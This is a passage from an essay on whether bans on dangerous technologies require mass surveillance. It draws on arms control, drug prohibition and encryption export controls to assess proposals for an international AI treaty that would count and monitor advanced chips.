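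Bostrom's argument also supports Joy's critics less than it may seem to. In the thought experiment, people need protection from a weapon that already exists, so the surveillance would be necessary even if nobody had tried to ban the research. Someone who feared such a weapon would have a strong reason to avoid discovering it. Bostrom thinks stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours holding back from particularly dangerous work, such as research on using lasers to enrich uranium.

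In an online forum post, *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, Leong (2020) asked whether a surveillance system could ignore everything except very large threats. A student of information science replied that governments would soon want to use it for lesser crimes. She preferred targeted records, like those American gun dealers keep, and thought they could work for synthetic biology. She did not expect them to work for cyberweapons, because people can write and run those on any computer.

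### When forbidden work looks like permitted work

Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two properties of a technology most affect the chances of an arms control agreement. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

Inspectors need closer access to detect cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is also widely used, that access exposes many other military and commercial secrets. Either problem alone is manageable, but together they produce what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where any inspection good enough to detect cheating reveals more than governments will accept.

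A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but it is isolated from the rest of the economy, so an inspector inside it learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Satellites also have both peaceful and military uses, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. But since the 1970s they have been harder to inspect without exposing other secrets, because armies and businesses came to depend on them for many purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered a civilian vehicle.

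The overlap between a technology's military and civilian uses can change. In 1964 a proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s it was putting missiles in underground silos and building separate rockets for space, and American officials stopped asking for inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 episodes involving 24 military technologies. Of the five episodes in the dead zone, only biological weapons had produced a treaty, and it has no inspectors. This fits their theory, but chemical weapons are a problem for it. They give chemical and modern biological technology the same scores. In both cases, military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, the military role is narrow and the civilian industry is large. Yet they place only biology in the dead zone, and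 chemical weapons have an elaborate inspection system. Something else must explain the difference, perhaps that an army needs tonnes of a chemical agent but can grow germs from a small sample.

The dead zone is a weak argument for watching citizens, because governments reject inspections there to protect secrets from one another.

### How easy the five cases were

The table lists scores for the five bans and two harder cases on the features that seem to make enforcement easier. Vaynman and Volpe rated how easy it is to tell military from civilian uses of nuclear, chemical and biological technology. The other scores are rough judgements.

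| Ban | Physical footprint | Who could break it | Demand | Telling forbidden from permitted | Harm from one violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Large | Dozens of states | Strong in a few states | Hard | A destroyed city |
| Chemical weapons | Large for an army, small for a murder | Most industrial states, some groups | Weak to moderate | Hard | One to thousands of deaths |
| Biological weapons | Small | Many states, some groups | Weak | Hard | A few deaths to a pandemic |
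| Recombinant DNA, 1976 | Small | Thousands of scientists | Strong | Hard | Feared to be large, proved negligible |
| Reproductive cloning | Moderate: eggs, a clinic, surrogates | Few skilled teams | Very weak | Easy after a birth | Harm to a few patients and children |
| Illegal drugs | Small | Millions of people | Very strong | Usually easy once found | Usually small |
| Exports of strong encryption | Almost none | Anyone with a computer | Strong | Hard | Usually small |

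Each of the five bans had at least one large advantage. The ban on biological weapons had the fewest, and weak demand probably did more than enforcement to keep those weapons rare. None of the seven cases combines strong demand, a small footprint, many capable people and catastrophic harm. The history of the five bans therefore cannot refute the objection for a technology that has all four.

Governments also tend to sign treaties they expect to be able to verify, which makes the enforcement record look better than it should. For example, the talks on anti-satellite weapons failed to produce a treaty, so they don't appear in that record.

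### Drug prohibition

Three UN treaties, adopted in 1961, 1971 and 1988, commit nearly every government to restricting the same main drugs. Buyers and sellers both want the sale, so neither usually reports it, and the police have to look for sales themselves.

In the United States, this search reached much further into private life than the weapons inspections did. In 1995 the Supreme Court allowed a school district to give student athletes random urine tests. In Oregon, federal agents pointed a heat-sensing camera at a man's house to look for lamps for growing cannabis indoors. The Court ruled five to four in 2001 that they had needed a warrant.

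The clearest example is a telephone database that the Drug Enforcement Administration kept from 1992 to 2013. The agency stored the numbers, times and dates of nearly all calls from the United States to as many as 116 countries, whether or not it suspected the callers of anything. It did not record the conversations, but this was mass surveillance used to enforce a ban. The government acknowledged the database in 2015 while prosecuting a man for exporting electrical equipment to Iran. Investigators had used it to find him, which is the kind of expansion the student on the forum predicted.

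Drug prohibition has not stopped production or use. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that in 2023, 316 million people used an illegal drug and cocaine production reached a record of more than 3,700 tonnes. Drugs even reach prisoners, whom guards watch more closely than any government watches its citizens. Prohibition probably still keeps prices higher and use lower than they would otherwise be.

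This is the best evidence that a ban can push a government towards mass surveillance. It also supports More's view that even a police state could fail to enforce a ban. The United States did not become a police state over drugs, partly because a single sale rarely does great harm, so governments can tolerate millions of violations. They could not tolerate so many if each one might destroy a city.

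A crop grown in open fields is much easier to suppress because anyone can see it. After the Taliban banned opium poppies in 2022, the area planted with them in Afghanistan fell by about 95 per cent within a year, according to UN estimates. The Taliban's authoritarian rule may also have helped.

### Strong encryption

During the Cold War, the United States classed encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence, as exporting weapons did. This case is unusual because the controls existed to protect surveillance. The government wanted to keep reading foreign messages.

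By the early 1990s, companies could generally export encryption software only if its keys were short, often 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher found such a key in eight days using spare machines. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would take 2⁸⁸ times as long.

US export controls on encryption software proved almost impossible to enforce. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years but brought no charges. Supporters published the program's code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books. In 1996 a federal court ruled that such code was speech protected by the Constitution.

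The Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have strongly encrypted phone calls but let the government keep a copy of the keys. Civil liberties groups and technology companies objected, and hardly anyone bought the chip. In January 2000 the government lifted most of its restrictions on exporting encryption.

The controls did have some effect. Many people used weak encryption for longer than they needed to, and in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, which left their visitors open to attack. But the policy failed to stop the idea from spreading, much as one would expect from Joy's contrast. The government then gave up the ban instead of searching homes for software. The totalitarianism objection leaves out the possibility that a government will give up a ban, which is tolerable when the technology is useful and each violation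 does little harm.

### Chips as a chokepoint

People who want to halt development of very powerful AI often cite earlier bans. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in 2023 that ordinary regulation can stop a field without a police state. One of his examples was American nuclear power, where regulation made new plants uneconomical for decades while other industries kept growing. Korzekwa (2023) draws on Heninger's research in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* and reports that safety rules raised the cost of building American plants tenfold.

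Heninger's critics replied that he had listed successes and left out failures, and that cheaper computing could eventually let people build dangerous AI at home. One added that it would also make surveillance cheaper, so past bans are a poor guide to what governments will be able to enforce. Korzekwa also finds it unclear who could have profited from the abandoned technologies, and thinks a success rate like that of nuclear regulation would be inadequate if a single AI system could endanger the world.

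A selection effect also works in the other direction, making restraint look rarer than it was. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas points out in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember the weapons states built and forget the ones they abandoned, such as American, British and Soviet plans for radioactive dust. Maas still thinks AI lacks many of the features that helped restraint in the past. For example, earlier projects often had no profitable uses until they were complete.

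Current proposals for an AI treaty treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would have governments find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. They consider this practical because the chips are expensive and the most advanced AI systems need thousands of them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that training runs use a lot of electricity, that exporters can refuse to sell chips, and that regulators can count the calculations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately. Building reliable meters into the chips would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years for the chips to become common enough.

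The If Anyone Builds It web page *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, written by advocates of a ban, argues that limits on AI research need not be more invasive for ordinary people than nuclear controls are. It concedes that in ten years a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development if chips and algorithms keep improving.

Better algorithms weaken the chokepoint by letting developers get the same result with fewer chips. Suppose a forbidden system needs 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year. After ten years it would need

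100,000 ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 98 chips,

which would fit in an ordinary office. If the number halved only every five years, the system would still need 25,000. These rates are invented, but they show why the speed of algorithmic progress matters so much. Scher and Thiergart also worry about distributed training, which spreads one project over many sites and might force inspectors to monitor fairly small data centres.

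Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because military and civilian systems look alike and governments will not want to reveal either. Counting chips avoids part of this problem because an inspector can do it without reading any software. Checking what the chips are doing is harder and could expose the secrets that governments and companies most want to protect. Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on what states do instead of what they possess, but other states could then respond to a violation only after it had done harm.

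Scher and colleagues would try to preserve the chokepoint by also restricting research into better algorithms. This part of their plan most resembles the encryption controls, because a researcher can write down an idea and send it abroad in seconds. They say the restrictions would be narrow. Researchers may also need many chips to test whether a new method works on a large scale, so monitoring the chips could slow the research too. If researchers can test their ideas on ordinary computers, governments would have to rely on their cooperation or watch many more people.
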